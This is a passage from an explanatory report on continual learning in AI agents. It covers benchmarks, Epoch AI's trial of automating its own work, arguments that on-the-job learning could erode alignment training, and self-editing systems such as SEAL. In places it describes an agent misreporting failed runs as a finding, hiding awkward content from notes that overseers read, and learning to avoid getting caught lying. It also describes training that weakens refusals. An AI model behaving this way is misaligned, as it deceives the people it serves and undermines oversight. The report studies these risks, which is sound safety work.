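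In the database task, systems often kept mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In sales forecasting, one system made the opposite mistake, twice giving a single year's result more weight than all the earlier evidence of the long-term trend. It first concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next round of feedback, it concluded that this forecast had been too low, and predicted a rise from 321 to 580.

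A third system failed to use data it had already received. By the fifteenth disease study, it had received data on family history, protein levels and cognitive tests. The new study lacked these variables, so the system needed the earlier data to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. It treated those groups as belonging to a different study, gave all 28 the same figures, and scored close to zero.

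The researchers also measured gains on the first problem after a change of conditions separately from gains on later problems. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on those first problems, whether it used the full record or ACE. Both systems adapted to current conditions but had to start nearly afresh when conditions changed.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined how much such results depend on the choice of tasks. They built some task sequences so that earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working would be useful later, and compared them with sequences without that guarantee. The tests covered coding, research and language reasoning, and the agents learned only through stored memory. One of the memory designs, MemProbe, stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experience that seems unreliable.

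Only the specially built sequences clearly distinguished better memory designs from worse ones. On the ordinary sequences, and on tasks held back for testing, gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agents perform worse. Asawa and colleagues also chose tasks in which experience was bound to be relevant, so the shares in the table are probably higher than the same systems would reach in a less orderly job. Experience is similarly relevant in some real work, such as closing a company's accounts every month, but a general assistant may do forty unrelated things in a week.

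Memory can do harm when lessons from different kinds of work interfere with each other. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on repairing programs of several recurring types. When the agent kept separate memories for each type, it scored 0.055 higher on average than an agent that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than an agent with one shared memory. The agent with shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory, even though each lesson had passed a test before the agent stored it. This supports the earlier doubt about pooling what many copies learn in different jobs.

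Some evidence is more positive. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five sequences of 100 tasks, with feedback and a chance to write or revise a file of skills after each task. Agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they did each one separately, but the benefit varied a great deal between models and subjects.

### Progress in 2026 came mostly from better starting models

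Newer models have overtaken all those in *Continual Learning Bench*, and they probably learn better within a session. For example, OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system acquires skills in an environment it has never seen. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

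This does not mean that newer models acquire a larger share of their competence in use. That share could rise or fall, because a newer model may learn more from experience but may also start out more capable, and so score higher even with its memory wiped.

The year's large gains in ability came mainly from training before release. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers successive models, each of which Anthropic trained and then released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Neither the faster improvement nor the better algorithms required models to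 keep learning after release.

Models became expert programmers and mathematicians without being able to learn on the job. This counts against the stronger form of the forecast, that AI would have limited economic use until it could do so. The narrower claim, that these models still could not replace most employees, has to be tested on the work employees do.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to hand some of its own work to six leading models. The eleven tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centers and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

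Epoch's staff graded the results against the criteria they use for one another's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The average may overstate how close the systems came to acceptable work, because the criteria they met could have been the easier ones.

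A second round in November included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

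Whether this supports the forecast depends on what went wrong. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would avoid that mistake on the first day at a new organization. The mistake reflects poor general judgment, which better training before release might correct.

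Most of the faults that Hong lists from November are also of this kind. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault, however, would hinder learning on the job, because a system that cannot tell that its work is worse than a colleague's would learn little from comparing the two. It is an example of the weak self-checking that Ryan Greenblatt identified in his reply to Patel.

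Graphic design is closer to what Patel has in mind. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The designer presumably had practice in that style and had heard what colleagues thought of earlier charts, so the test partly compares someone who has learned the job with a system that has not. Picking out the key findings may be a similar case, because what counts as important depends partly on what Epoch's readers already know.

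Most of the faults therefore look like failures of judgment or self-checking, and fewer look like failures to learn the job. The test can't show the exact proportions because no model received comments and tried again. A better test would give a model several months of similar assignments with an editor's corrections, then compare its work with the work of the same model after its memory was wiped. Testing a capable person new to Epoch under the same conditions would also help.

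Ordinary model improvements have already let Epoch's staff partly automate a small piece of the work, basic chart-making. Epoch removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average score also rose by 17 points in less than a month through a new release, without any learning at Epoch. Astra made no such gain.

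Epoch's tasks are only parts of a job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. Another is dealing with the same people over a long period, where a system that forgets each meeting would be at a clear disadvantage.

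### How much present competence comes from use

For a chatbot without a memory feature, the lasting share is zero. For agents that keep some record of their work, the bug-fixing task in *Continual Learning Bench* is probably the best guide, since programming is one of their main uses. On that task, the median share acquired in use across the twelve systems was about 9 percent. The best system reached 28 percent, while the worst had a share of minus 30 percent because it took longer with its experience than without it.

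A reasonable estimate for ordinary agent work in late 2026 is therefore about a tenth, though anything from nothing to a third would fit the evidence. The figure can exceed half for work built around one unfamiliar system, like the database task. The estimate is based on 19 bugs and on models that are now several generations old. Because the score rewards speed, the figure might also be quite different for the quality of a finished report. Newer tests are closer to office work. For example, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles with series of five linked assignments, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows agents through successive machine-learning research projects.

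The share measures what a system loses when someone wipes its memory, but that memory is useful only because the starting model can read and apply it. An untrained network with the same notes would score zero. Gain also measures only competence, and a system could become much better at its job while its refusals stayed the same, or the reverse.

*Continual Learning Bench* states a hope of adding systems that change their weights as they work. So far, all the measured gains depend on stored text, which an operator can still delete.

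## The argument that later learning would outweigh alignment training

If AI systems come to gain most of their competence after release, as Patel expected in 2025, their values might change as well. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a conference keynote, warned that many methods of alignment and evaluation assume a single fixed model. The fullest statement of the argument is *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, which Owen Terry, Achu Menon and others published in June 2026 as part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

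1. A developer chooses the data for alignment training. After release, a system that learns on the job gets its data from the work, and nobody has selected that data for its effect on the system's values.
2. The work rewards success at the job, and in some jobs a system can succeed by doing things that alignment training discouraged.
3. Learning from such rewards changes what the system tends to pursue or refuse, as well as what it can do.
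4. The system goes on learning in this way for a long time, and nothing limits or reverses the changes.
5. Its values therefore come to depend more on its work than on its alignment training.

Terry and colleagues present the conclusion as a serious possibility and say the amount of drift depends on whether updates are bounded. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4.

### What the work would teach

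During post-training, a developer can remove exercises that reward cheating and mix in enough alignment examples to keep the model aligned. Terry and colleagues treat deployment as a further round of post-training with a different objective, doing well at whatever job the deployer assigns. They compare this with what happens to people at work. Lawyers and consultants who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, salespeople often get better at manipulating others, and people whose pay depends on engagement may drift toward attention-grabbing content. They also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

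The comparison with people is plausible, but the post gives no figures for it, and people who are comfortable with sales pressure may be more likely to choose sales in the first place. Many jobs also reward the conduct that developers want. A bookkeeper who hides errors usually gets caught. What an AI learns on the job would depend heavily on how its deployer measures success. A sales agent scored on revenue alone would learn different lessons from one also scored on complaints and returned goods.

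Step 3 depends on how training in one situation affects behavior in others, which researchers still can't predict well. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It has many unexpected triggers, so a deployer could cause it without meaning harm. Terry and colleagues also worry about jobs that take weeks, because long tasks may push a system toward judging its actions only by their results.

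### How reflection could change an agent's values

An agent's values might also change without any bad incentive. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His main human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. This gives them clear answers in cases where their old values gave none, but they also have to accept some conclusions that most people reject.

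According to Ngo, an agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving its existing values and goals. An AI that values emotional connections with users and appearing trustworthy might simplify these into a desire for influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. The second change might be welcome, but Ngo thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect.

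Terry and colleagues list several things that might prompt an agent to reflect on its main values:

- *Conflicting goals.* An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will find that these goals sometimes conflict, and may decide to rank one above the others.
- *Encouragement from the developer.* Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing the values the company wants the model to have, expresses the hope that Claude will examine those values and genuinely endorse them.
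- *Unfamiliar situations.* Human preferences may give no clear guidance, so the agent has to work out what people would want.
- *New beliefs about the world.* The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that changed its mind about consciousness might similarly revise its view of whose welfare matters.

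An ordinary chatbot loses any conclusion about how to weigh its values when the session ends, but an agent with a lasting memory can keep it. Suppose a client wants reassurance about a sales forecast, but the figures don't justify any. An AI office assistant might settle the conflict between honesty and helpfulness by writing itself the note "protect the relationship first", and then follow it with every later client. The new priority could also spread to any copies that share its memory.

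But reflection may not go that far. An agent needs to think about strategies and subgoals to do its job, but it can do that without questioning its most basic aims. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series, takes this objection seriously and also accepts that alignment training might give an agent values good enough to survive reflection. Ngo points out that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food. He expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains and so have less need to simplify.

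Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. A model might start out wanting to acquire resources in general, then learn in settings where money is the only resource, and end up wanting only money. In an agent that does one narrow job all year, concretization seems at least as likely as systematization.

*Perspectives on continual learning*, part of the series, surveys a small group of AI safety researchers on this question. Eight of nine thought language-model agents that learn continually would reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to transform the economy. The paper calls the survey "fairly low-effort", and the sample is too small to settle anything, but the answers suggest that many who expect reflection do not expect it to change an agent's goals much.

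### Why it matters which training comes last

At present, safety measures have what Terry and colleagues call a last-mover advantage. The developer freezes the weights after alignment training, so no later training can undo it. If a system keeps learning after release, the latest changes come from what it learns on the job.

Those changes could make a refusal ineffective without erasing it. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, explains that alignment training attaches a behavior to the concepts a model has at the time, such as its concept of deception or harm. Later learning may alter those concepts. For example, a marketing agent might come to treat invented customer reviews as ordinary draft copy. It would still refuse to deceive people, but it would no longer regard a request for invented reviews as deception.

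Another safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Terry and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as showing that this is currently the strongest defense against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes. But an agent that keeps learning could pick up the missing material after release, and a malicious user could supply it in small, hard-to-detect pieces. Some survey respondents replied that agents with web search can already find such material, and that filtering would still shape a model's early concepts and tendencies.

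Tests before release would also be less informative. Testers can run a model through thousands of invented situations, but it is much harder to invent a convincing memory of several months' work, in which each event leads to the next.

How much of its alignment training a model would lose depends on how strongly late training affects it. RLHF, which comes late in training, has a large effect, but developers design it to change behavior, which is not the purpose of most office work. A model that spent a year learning from processing invoices might still refuse almost all the same requests.

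### Byrnes's stronger claim

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, with no concern for whether people live or die. Part of his case concerns what he calls open-ended continual learning. He means something like what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields of knowledge and building further fields on them without anyone supplying new training data.

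Byrnes asks what it would take for language models to do the same. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find comparable scientific progress. He thinks the models would have to store their new knowledge in their weights, and that some mechanism would have to select ideas by their results, because errors would build up if the models kept whatever seemed right. Over the centuries, the selected material would make up more and more of what the models had learned, and the influence of pretraining would fade. Byrnes thinks that today's models behave decently because pretraining taught them to imitate people, and that only the drive for results would remain once that influence was gone.

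In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that notes and long context would not be enough. He imagines a developer who removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what they teach. A language model passes its context through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks the model would run out of layers before it had worked through this chain of ideas. He thinks its own notes would be just as hard to understand, because it would have to interpret them from scratch each time. A person who studies the same books for months can build on earlier lessons because the brain changes along the way.

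A commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers absorb quickly, so that it could use each new idea in the next step. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In March 2026, Byrnes also cited as evidence that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models have since solved famous open problems without any lasting learning after release. Solving a known problem is still different from founding a field, so his claim could still be true, but there is now less evidence for it.

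Byrnes's claim may barely apply to ordinary jobs, because they don't involve creating a new science. A video editor might spend six months learning a host's taste, for example, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* makes the same point about AI workers in general. Byrnes himself doubts that language models can do open-ended learning at all and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system. His argument applies best to the hardest research, such as work on cancer or mathematics. Terry and colleagues accept that such research might require unbounded weight updates, and think companies might keep those agents mostly in-house.

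For other work, text notes may be enough. Under the plan in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, real gains in intelligence come only with the next model, so the developer could give each new model alignment training before it took over the notes.

### Why trained values might last

Developers can continue alignment training after release. Terry and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that character training will improve enough to withstand a good deal of later learning, and they suggest that companies could continue it during deployment, perhaps daily. *A list of research directions in character training* describes one method. A stronger model with the constitution in its context window first helps train the target model to give answers consistent with it. The target model then learns from transcripts in which it answers questions about the constitution or two copies of the model discuss the document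 for ten turns.

Chen and colleagues express the general idea of continual alignment as a quantity for training to minimize. Leaving out an optional term for stored records of past preferences, it is

loss = failure to meet current preferences + λ × departure from earlier aligned behavior.

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly training preserves the earlier behavior. If it is too low, new lessons override the old values, and if it is too high, the system can't make changes that people want, such as following a new regulation. Small permitted changes could also add up to a large one over a year if the developer compares each update only with last week's version. Comparing every version with the starting model would avoid this.

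Byrnes doubts that ordinary training can restrain a system that learns mainly from results. He argues that such a system turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". By the same reasoning, it might learn to give the right answers in character training and behave differently on the job.

Another reply is that an agent interprets new experience through the values it already has. A salesperson who cares about honesty can get better at selling and still be troubled when a successful pitch misleads a customer. If an AI system judged its work by its trained values in the same way, learning could strengthen them. Ngo's conservatism would help, since an agent that wants to preserve its values has a reason to resist lessons that conflict with them.

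People have some protection that current models lack, however. Byrnes thinks about a tenth of the human brain is hardwired and supplies instincts, while the rest learns from scratch, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*. Experience at work presumably can't rewrite much of the hardwired part. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has pointed out that a language model's trained values are stored in the same weights that later training changes. The reply also depends on an agent judging its own conduct reliably, but leading models still preferred their own work to better human work in Epoch AI's November test.

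### A toy model

A small calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. The numbers are only an illustration. Let aₙ be the share of a trained disposition, such as unwillingness to mislead customers, that remains after n updates. If each update replaces 1 percent of what is left with whatever the job rewards, then

aₙ = 0.99ⁿ.

About half remains after 69 updates, 37 percent after 100 and less than 1 percent after 500.

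Now suppose that every tenth update is character training, which replaces 1 percent of whatever the system has become with the original disposition. On average,

aₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × aₙ + 0.01 × 0.1.

The share stops falling when aₙ reaches 0.1, so the disposition settles near 10 percent. In this model, if all updates are equally strong, the disposition always settles near the proportion of updates that restore it. If the character-training updates were nine times as strong as the others, it would settle near one half.

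If the developer limits the total change in the disposition to 30 percent, at least 70 percent remains however long the system works. Without such a limit, the loss might still slow, because a worker learns less each month as the job becomes familiar. If each update is 1 percent smaller than the one before, the remaining share never falls below about 37 percent.

The model can also include the idea that values protect themselves. Suppose that the usual loss of 1 percent per update is multiplied by the share already lost, so that a system with nearly intact values hardly changes. A system that starts with 99 percent of its values intact then takes about 460 updates to fall to half. After that the values offer less protection, and the remaining share continues toward zero.

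| Assumption | After 100 updates | After 500 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update replaces 1% of what is left | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| One update in ten restores the disposition | 43% | 11% | 10% |
| Total change cannot exceed 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each update is 1% smaller than the last | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Existing values resist change (starting at 99%) | 97% | 40% | 0% |

Byrnes expects something like the first row, because open-ended learning never runs out of new material and a limit on change would stop that learning. Those who favor continued character training deny that all updates push in the same direction. Those who think agents learn through their existing values dispute the constant rate of loss, but in this model resistance from those values alone would just delay the decline. Supporters of text notes expect bounded changes to be enough for most jobs. For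 a job that gives a system no reason to mislead anyone, the rate of loss might be close to zero from the start.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence on the rate. It tracked 15 aspects of alignment while models learned new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest and fastest changes, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers caused much smaller but nonzero ones. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the aspects most affected, so assuming a single rate for all dispositions is too simple. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model only partly reduced the drift from fine-tuning, so in practice such a penalty may not provide the firm floor in the table's third row.

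### What later learning could improve

In the toy model, every change counts as a loss, which is fair only if the starting values were right. Alignment training is imperfect, and Terry and colleagues think continual learning could also help correct it. If an agent behaved badly in a situation nobody had foreseen, the developer could quickly train it to do better, which might work more reliably than adding another line to its instructions. One survey respondent thought a system could come to understand human values better over time. However, Terry and colleagues warn that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

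Memories in plain language would also give supervisors more to check. An agent's reasoning on one task shows only what it is thinking at that moment, while its notes could show what it has concluded over several months. A commenter on the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake. But an agent might not act on its notes, or might learn that people read them and leave out anything awkward. Researchers have only begun to study whether stored memories faithfully reflect what an agent does.

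An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better. OpenAI's reasoning models, at least, lose the record of their reasoning after each answer. If the developer later asks one to admit to misconduct, it may no longer have the relevant information. A lasting memory would preserve that information, but the agent would still have to report it honestly, and later learning might weaken its trained disposition to be honest.

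## SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

SEAL, a system that a group at MIT presented in June 2025, lets a model decide much of what it trains on. In most plans for on-the-job learning, people or fixed software decide this. The model in SEAL writes training data for its own updates or chooses the training settings, and the researchers call the result a self-edit. A model that chooses what it learns might carry its trained values into later learning, because those values could affect its choices. How far this happens depends on what the system rewards.

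### Test-time training on puzzles

SEAL grew out of test-time training, in which a model's weights change while it is in use, to suit the material in front of it. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The method has four steps:

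1. Make practice puzzles by holding back one of the examples and treating it as the question. Rotating the grids, swapping colors and reordering the examples can turn a handful of pairs into as many as 250 practice puzzles.
2. Fit an adapter to the practice puzzles in a small number of training steps.
3. Answer the real puzzle with the adapter in place. The model solves several rotated or flipped versions, and the most common answers win.
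4. Discard the adapter, and start the next puzzle from the original weights.

On 400 puzzles, this raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The researchers had already trained the model on similar puzzles, and part of the gain came from the voting. The method reached 53.0 percent with another group's model and 61.9 percent when combined with a system that writes small programs, close to the human average of 60.2 percent. General models soon did better without it; OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 82.8 percent.

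On a sample of 80 puzzles, separate adapters solved seven more than a single shared adapter. On a set of language tasks, sharing an adapter helped, probably because the instructions made it obvious which task was which.

This result shows that training on a few examples can give a model an ability it lacked when the examples were only in its prompt. The method is not continual learning, because the adapter is used for only one puzzle.

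### One passage through SEAL

The 2024 method used the same recipe for every puzzle. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write its own recipe. The main experiment aims to put the content of a short passage into the model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Suppose the passage describes a lighthouse completed in 1871, after four years of work, to replace a wooden tower that had burned down.

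1. *Read.* The model receives the passage and a request to list its implications.
2. *Write.* It writes statements such as "Construction began in 1867" and "There was a lighthouse here before 1871". This list is the self-edit. The model writes five different lists.
3. *Train.* For each list, the software fine-tunes a fresh adapter on the list and the passage.
4. *Test.* The updated model answers questions such as "When did work on the lighthouse begin?" without the passage. The software repeats the training and test three times for each list, and averages the scores.
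5. *Reward.* If the five lists lead to scores of 40, 33, 60, 47 and 27 percent, the third gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
6. *Improve the writer.* After 50 passages, the researchers fine-tune the model to write the 50 winning lists when it sees those passages.

There are two loops here. The inner loop trains an adapter on a self-edit, and the outer loop uses the test results to make the model a better writer of self-edits. In symbols,

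inner loop: θ′ = θ after fine-tuning on the self-edit;

outer loop: reward = 1 if θ′ does better on the test than θ, otherwise 0.

That is the general rule, but in the passage experiment only the best of the five lists earns the reward. The system discards the adapters after each test, so the outer loop improves how the model writes lists without trying to store the lighthouse facts. A round takes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short training runs, or about six hours on two high-end chips.

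### How well the self-edits worked

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights, then tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They also trained it on all 200 passages at once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
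| The passage and the model's lists, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage without the restatements achieved almost nothing. After two rounds, the small model wrote training data that helped it slightly more than data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

The wording of the request mattered about as much as the outer loop. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it scored 49.4 percent without reinforcement learning, more than SEAL achieved with its standard request. Two rounds of the outer loop raised this to 55.6 percent. Across the five requests they tried, the outer loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. Even the best version missed more than four questions in ten, although the researchers had chosen passages that the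 model understands well when it can see them. For plain facts, a text note would probably have worked better.

The second experiment used ARC again, with a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each self-edit was a short list of settings that specified which kinds of practice puzzles to make, how strongly and how long to train, and which parts of the text to train on. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, and the outer loop rewarded those that led to a correct answer. Zweiger and colleagues then tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 attempts, 29 (72.5 percent) succeeded, compared with 20 percent before the outer loop and none when the model only read the examples. Settings chosen by people solved all eight puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles that such settings could solve. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance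 on ARC as a whole and are not comparable with the 2024 results.

### Self-edits in sequence

An AI worker would have to keep its updates, and they would accumulate. To test the effect, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Over eight updates, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse. Training had not rewarded the model for retaining anything, and the researchers suggest penalizing self-edits that damage earlier learning. Eight passages is a very short test, since an office assistant might read that many documents in a morning.

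*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern through the reward, which has one term for what the model has just learned and another for what it has forgotten. The model processes a stream of texts, writes out which parts of the network each update should change, and keeps every update in its weights.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to reduce forgetting, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text toward the teacher's. Shenfeld's earlier paper, *RL's Razor*, linked forgetting to KL divergence from the starting model, and this method keeps that divergence small. On a tool-use task, the teacher's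 divergence was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers in the ordinary way.

With this method, a 7-billion-weight model learned science questions, tool use and medical questions one after another and kept all three skills, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged the earlier skills each time a new one was trained. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It then answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 91 percent for a model that could look up the right article. But a 3-billion-weight model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, because small models learn too little from the expert's answer to be good teachers.

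It also needs an expert's answer to every question, which a deployed agent would rarely have. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method whose teacher instead sees feedback such as error messages, which a coding agent gets plenty of.

### Learning for a single problem, and editing weights directly

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply reinforcement learning to one hard problem at a time. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In each of 50 steps the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them and training adjusts an adapter, at a cost of about $500 per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. The method therefore weights each attempt in proportion to

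e^(βR),

where R is its score and β (beta) is a number that the software adjusts during training. With β = 4, an attempt that scores 1 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0.5.

The method set records on most of the problems the researchers tried. For example, it produced a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Only the solution matters after a run, so nobody needs to keep the altered model. Drift is therefore less of a concern than in an assistant that goes on to work for another client.

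Two papers from November 2026 go further than SEAL and let a model change its weights without training. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights compares its internal activity on problems it solved and problems it failed, then writes a short program that alters its weights. If the change raises its score on 500 hidden mathematics problems, the software makes the change permanent, and the altered model writes the next program. Over five rounds, the software accepted four changes, and accuracy on a separate test rose from 76.3 to 77.8 percent.

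*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for another 27-billion-weight model, from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on new mathematics problems. The gain came from raising one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers hit the length limit. Smaller models were bad at making such changes, and one with 9 billion weights submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

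### What alignment training controls

Alignment training can influence these systems through the model that writes the edits. A model trained to be accurate should tend to list true implications, and one trained to refuse dangerous requests might also refuse to write training data on the same subjects. SEAL's passage experiment lacked this influence because it used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no post-training. The model in the ARC experiment did have post-training, but trained values have little bearing on the choice of a learning rate.

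The outer loop then updates the model that writes the lists, and it rewards only correct answers. Suppose one list about the lighthouse includes an invented scandal about its keeper. If no question mentions the keeper, that list can still score highest. The model would then retain the false story for as long as it kept the adapter, and the outer loop would train it to write more lists like that one. The reward would not penalize a self-edit for weakening refusals either.

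The reward neither penalizes nor favors such effects. Training on facts about lighthouses may hardly affect refusals. The danger is greater when bad conduct raises the reward. For example, a sales agent rewarded only for revenue could learn to write self-edits that make it more misleading.

As in continual alignment, a developer could penalize any loss on a fixed set of safety tests, here by subtracting it from the reward. The forgetting term in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* similarly penalizes the loss of earlier knowledge. Safety tests would slow down a process that already takes 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, and the model might learn to preserve its safe behavior only on the kinds of request in the tests. Alternatively, a separate teacher model could write the self-edits, as Zweiger and colleagues mention. If the developer stopped training the teacher after alignment training,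 the teacher's values could not drift, though the student's still could.

Self-distillation lets a model's trained values influence every update, because the model is its own teacher. If the teacher stays honest after reading an expert's answer, the student learns from an honest example. But if that answer is a misleading sales pitch, it might sway the teacher. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher would also slowly follow any drift in the student. Students also pick up unintended habits. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because the teacher did so.

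Small permitted changes can add up here too. Zhang and Li allow an edit to change each block of weights by at most 10 percent of its current size, so five edits at the limit could add up to

1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 61 percent

of the original size. The edits in their experiment may have been much smaller, and the software stores each one so that people can reverse it.

In SEAL's passage experiment, supervisors could read each list before the model trained on it and strike out any mention of the keeper's scandal. They could not, however, read the resulting change in the model's weights.

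No published study appears to have measured refusals or honesty after self-edits like SEAL's. Zweiger and colleagues measured only task accuracy, and the main results of the two November papers are also accuracy scores. Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested self-distillation, did include TruthfulQA in their check for lost abilities. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but their main score averages it with five other benchmarks. TruthfulQA also doesn't measure whether a model misleads people when it knows the truth.

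The closest evidence comes from studies of test-time training where the model did not write its own data. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that this training weakened refusals, in some smaller models even when the training material was not harmful. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning during use strengthened whichever response to harmful requests was already more common, refusing or complying. SEAL also relies on brief fine-tuning of an adapter, so a developer should not assume that refusals would survive it.

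## Titans and other models with a memory that trains as they read

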